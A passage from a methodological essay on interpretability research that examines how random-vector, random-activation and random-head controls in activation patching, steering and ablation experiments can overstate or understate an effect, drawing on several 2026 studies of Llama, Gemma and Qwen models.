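Changing the donor tests the more specific claim that one group of heads carries the rule itself. If it does, a donor with the same rule but different words should work as well as one that shares words with the target prompt. In Llama 3.1-8B, either donor raised accuracy from 59.5% to 83.0% for the ABA rule with one example. In Gemma, the donor that shared words raised accuracy from 16.5% to 70.5%, but the donor with different words raised it only to 54.0%. The heads in Gemma therefore seem to carry something about the words as well as the rule.

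Wessel also took the same heads' activations from donor prompts that followed either the ABA or the ABB rule and patched them into a prompt without examples. The patched model tended to repeat the first word with an ABA donor and the second with an ABB donor. This is better evidence than the comparison with random heads, because both donors supply natural activations to the same heads and differ mainly in the rule.

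### Random activations on arithmetic problems

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, tested a model with half a billion parameters on 32 arithmetic word problems. They copied attention-head outputs from runs where the model reasoned step by step into runs where it answered directly. They then measured how far the patched runs' next-token probabilities were from those of the reasoning runs, on a scale from 0 (identical) to about 0.69.

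The average distance was 0.3865 without a patch, 0.2415 with activations from the same problem, and 0.2594 with activations from a different problem. Activations from a different problem therefore gave about 88% of the improvement, while random activations failed to reproduce it. Most of the effect didn't depend on which problem the model had reasoned about, but a researcher who had run only the random control could easily have concluded that the patch carried the reasoning about the problem at hand.

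The comparison with random activations was also uneven. For every problem, Dura and colleagues selected the heads that brought the output closest to the reasoning run, so the search itself helped reduce the reported distances. The random version also used a search, but with only one random vector per head, whereas the main search could choose among activations from nouns, verbs, numbers and other kinds of word. A fairer control would try as many random vectors per head as there are kinds of word, and match their size to real activations.

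### Equal norm is not equal effect

For a small change, the effect of adding a vector is approximately

effect = |w| × r × cos θ

where |w| is the rate at which the output changes along the most sensitive direction, r is the vector's length and θ is the angle between the vector and that direction. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√d. With 3,584 dimensions, the size of the residual stream in one common 7-billion-parameter model, that is 0.017. A random vector therefore typically has less than 2% of the effect of an equally long vector in the most sensitive direction.

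A tested vector can therefore easily have a larger effect than a random one. If its cosine with the sensitive direction were only 0.1, its effect would be about six times the typical random effect, even though just 1% of its squared length would lie along that direction. Adding more random vectors hardly helps, because almost none of them would have a cosine as high as 0.1.

A random intervention that matches the real one only in its number of dimensions is a poor control. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained language models to track the state of a puzzle and write it down after every move. Part of each state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit inside the model by editing only 16 dimensions, without changing the written text. The model then applied the next move to the edited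 state in 80% of test cases in one puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits with the same number of dimensions.

Projecting a vector onto 16 random dimensions out of 3,584 leaves only about 7% of its length, so a random edit made this way would need rescaling for a fair comparison. Shih and colleagues had better evidence from a test that kept the edited state but changed the next move. The model's answer changed with the move, which suggests that the edit supplied a state to compute from rather than a fixed answer.

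### When equal size changes the finding

Shih and colleagues also tested function vectors, a steering method that averages the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts with correct examples. They added the vector to prompts whose examples had scrambled answers, to see if it restored performance on the task. They tested Qwen on changing verbs from present to past tense and Llama on translating English into Spanish.

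| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the vector, compared with the median natural change | 77 times | 26 times |
| Share of the reference effect | 54% | 82% |

The natural change is the difference between the model's states on the correct and scrambled prompts at the steered layer. The reference effect comes from copying the correct prompt's state into that layer and every later one.

In these settings, the function vector controls the output without recreating the state that the model normally reaches at that layer. At full strength, the vector looks like the signal that specifies the task, but it had almost no effect when scaled down to the size of the natural change. Copying the natural state at that one layer also produced less than 2% of the reference effect.

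When the directions had the same large size, Llama responded selectively to the task's own vector, while Qwen also responded to several other structured directions. Much of the effect in Qwen may therefore not be specific to the task. Shih and colleagues conclude that researchers have to measure a steering vector's specificity and can't infer it from how they built the vector.

In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, equal strength caused the opposite problem by making an effect look smaller. They normally set the steering strength separately for each feature, so that the model's first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. When they used one strength for every feature, the rate of successful self-correction never exceeded 1.0%, compared with 3.8% in the main experiment. The shared strength turned some outputs into gibberish and hardly affected others.

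Matching on effect is often more sensible than matching on norm, but the effect used for matching must differ from the one under test. If a researcher tuned a random vector until it changed the answer as often as the tested vector did, the two would score the same by construction. It would be better to match them on how much they disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text.

When an intervention ablates features, a random control should match the norm of the whole change. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, ablated the SAE features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. This lowered the probability of the answer, while ablating random features had effects close to zero, even when the removed vectors had the same norm.

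However, ablating the same number of features with the largest activations lowered the probability slightly more than ablating the shared features did. The shared features probably include many of the largest ones, so a feature's activation size may predict its importance about as well as its role in reasoning does. Wang and colleagues treat ablating the largest features as an upper bound, but it is also a useful control because choosing features by size requires no theory of what they mean.

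### Harder controls

Covariance-matched noise is random, but it varies most in the directions where the network's own activations vary most. Suppose a state has 1,000 dimensions, and natural activations have a standard deviation of 10 along ten of them and 1 along the rest. Ordinary random vectors put 1% of their squared length in those ten dimensions on average. Noise with the natural covariance puts about 50% there:

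(10 × 10²) / (10 × 10² + 990 × 1²) = 1,000 / 1,990

If the later layers use only those ten dimensions, the matched noise will have about seven times the typical effect of an ordinary random vector of the same length.

A matched random intervention is still not a very strict control. In *What Would Falsify It?*, matched random directions were easier to beat than directions fitted to shuffled data. Matched noise also reproduces only the overall spread of the activations, not their clusters.

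Real activations from other inputs preserve more of the natural structure than random ones, so they can be a much stricter control. Dura and colleagues found that activations from another problem produced most of the effect that random activations failed to produce. An equally large effect from an unrelated input counts against the claim that a patch carries specific content, but it can support a claim that the effect is general. For example, McKenzie and colleagues also steered with vectors made from the titles of random Wikipedia articles. The model corrected itself successfully in 3.6% of 278 responses, so the behaviour doesn't seem to depend on steering with SAE features.

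Heads can have harder controls as well. When Dura and colleagues patched random activations into each head, they also learned which heads were most sensitive to arbitrary changes. They then ablated several sets of heads and measured accuracy on the same 32 problems:

| Heads ablated | Step-by-step reasoning | Direct answer | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 31.3% | 34.4% |
| Chosen by patching from the reasoning run | 0.0% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
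| Chosen by patching random activations | 12.5% | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| Chosen at random | 37.5% | 15.6% | 34.4% |

On step-by-step reasoning, the heads from the main search did 37.5 points more damage than random heads, but only 12.5 points (four problems) more than the sensitive heads. On direct answers, the sensitive heads did more damage than the heads chosen on the basis of the theory. Much of the apparent specificity therefore came from comparing important heads with unimportant ones.

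### A cap on the random effect

Subtracting the average random effect can hide how disruptive random interventions are. Suppose a tested vector changes a logit difference by 3 at each of two sites, and four random vectors have these effects:

| Site | Random effects | Average | Average size, ignoring sign | Control-adjusted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, −0.1, 0.2, −0.2 | 0 | 0.15 | 3 |
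| B | 2, −2, 1.5, −1.5 | 0 | 1.75 | 3 |

The control-adjusted effect is the same at both sites, but at site B almost any change moves the output a long way. The tested vector may have pushed a fragile part of the network in a convenient direction. To guard against this, a researcher can set a cap on the random effect in advance, as well as requiring the tested effect to exceed the random effect. For example, if 95% of random effects had to be smaller than 0.5 in either direction, site B would fail however large the contrast was.

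Ablating randomly chosen heads lowered the accuracy of Dura and colleagues' model on step-by-step reasoning by 28 points. Ablating the selected heads had a larger effect, but the model was fragile enough that removing almost any group of that size may reduce accuracy.

Wessel's test of function vectors has a similar weakness. On prompts without examples, adding the vector for the ABB rule raised accuracy from 11.0% to 88.5%, while adding a random vector of the same norm lowered it to 0.5%. This rules out the idea that any large push produces the right answer, but the random vector evidently disrupted the model's ordinary behaviour, and outperforming a disrupted model is a weak test. On the ABA rule, the random vector lowered accuracy from 1.0% to 0%, so the damage was almost invisible. Checking only that accuracy with the random vector stayed below a set limit would have missed this damage,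 so it is worth measuring the vector's effect on a task the model can already do.

Disturbing a model can also raise its score. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, mixed 20% of the average activation into a model's late layers and scored its predictions three tokens ahead. On maths solutions, a single space became the top prediction at 70–91% of positions, whatever the right token was. Accuracy on whitespace tokens rose from about 2% to between 79% and 95%, although the average activation contained nothing about the particular problem. If the expected answer in a patching experiment were such a default, a patch could look successful just by disturbing the model. A random vector might not trigger the same default, so subtracting its effect wouldn't necessarily remove the error. It helps to check which outputs the control produces,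 as well as how often it produces the expected one.

When a site fails the cap, the researcher can often reduce the strength of the intervention and try again. Wessel's function vector for the ABA rule raised accuracy to 86% at a strength of 25, and accuracy was still 55% at a strength of 10. Repeating the random control at the lower strength would show whether the vector still works at a size where random vectors do little harm.
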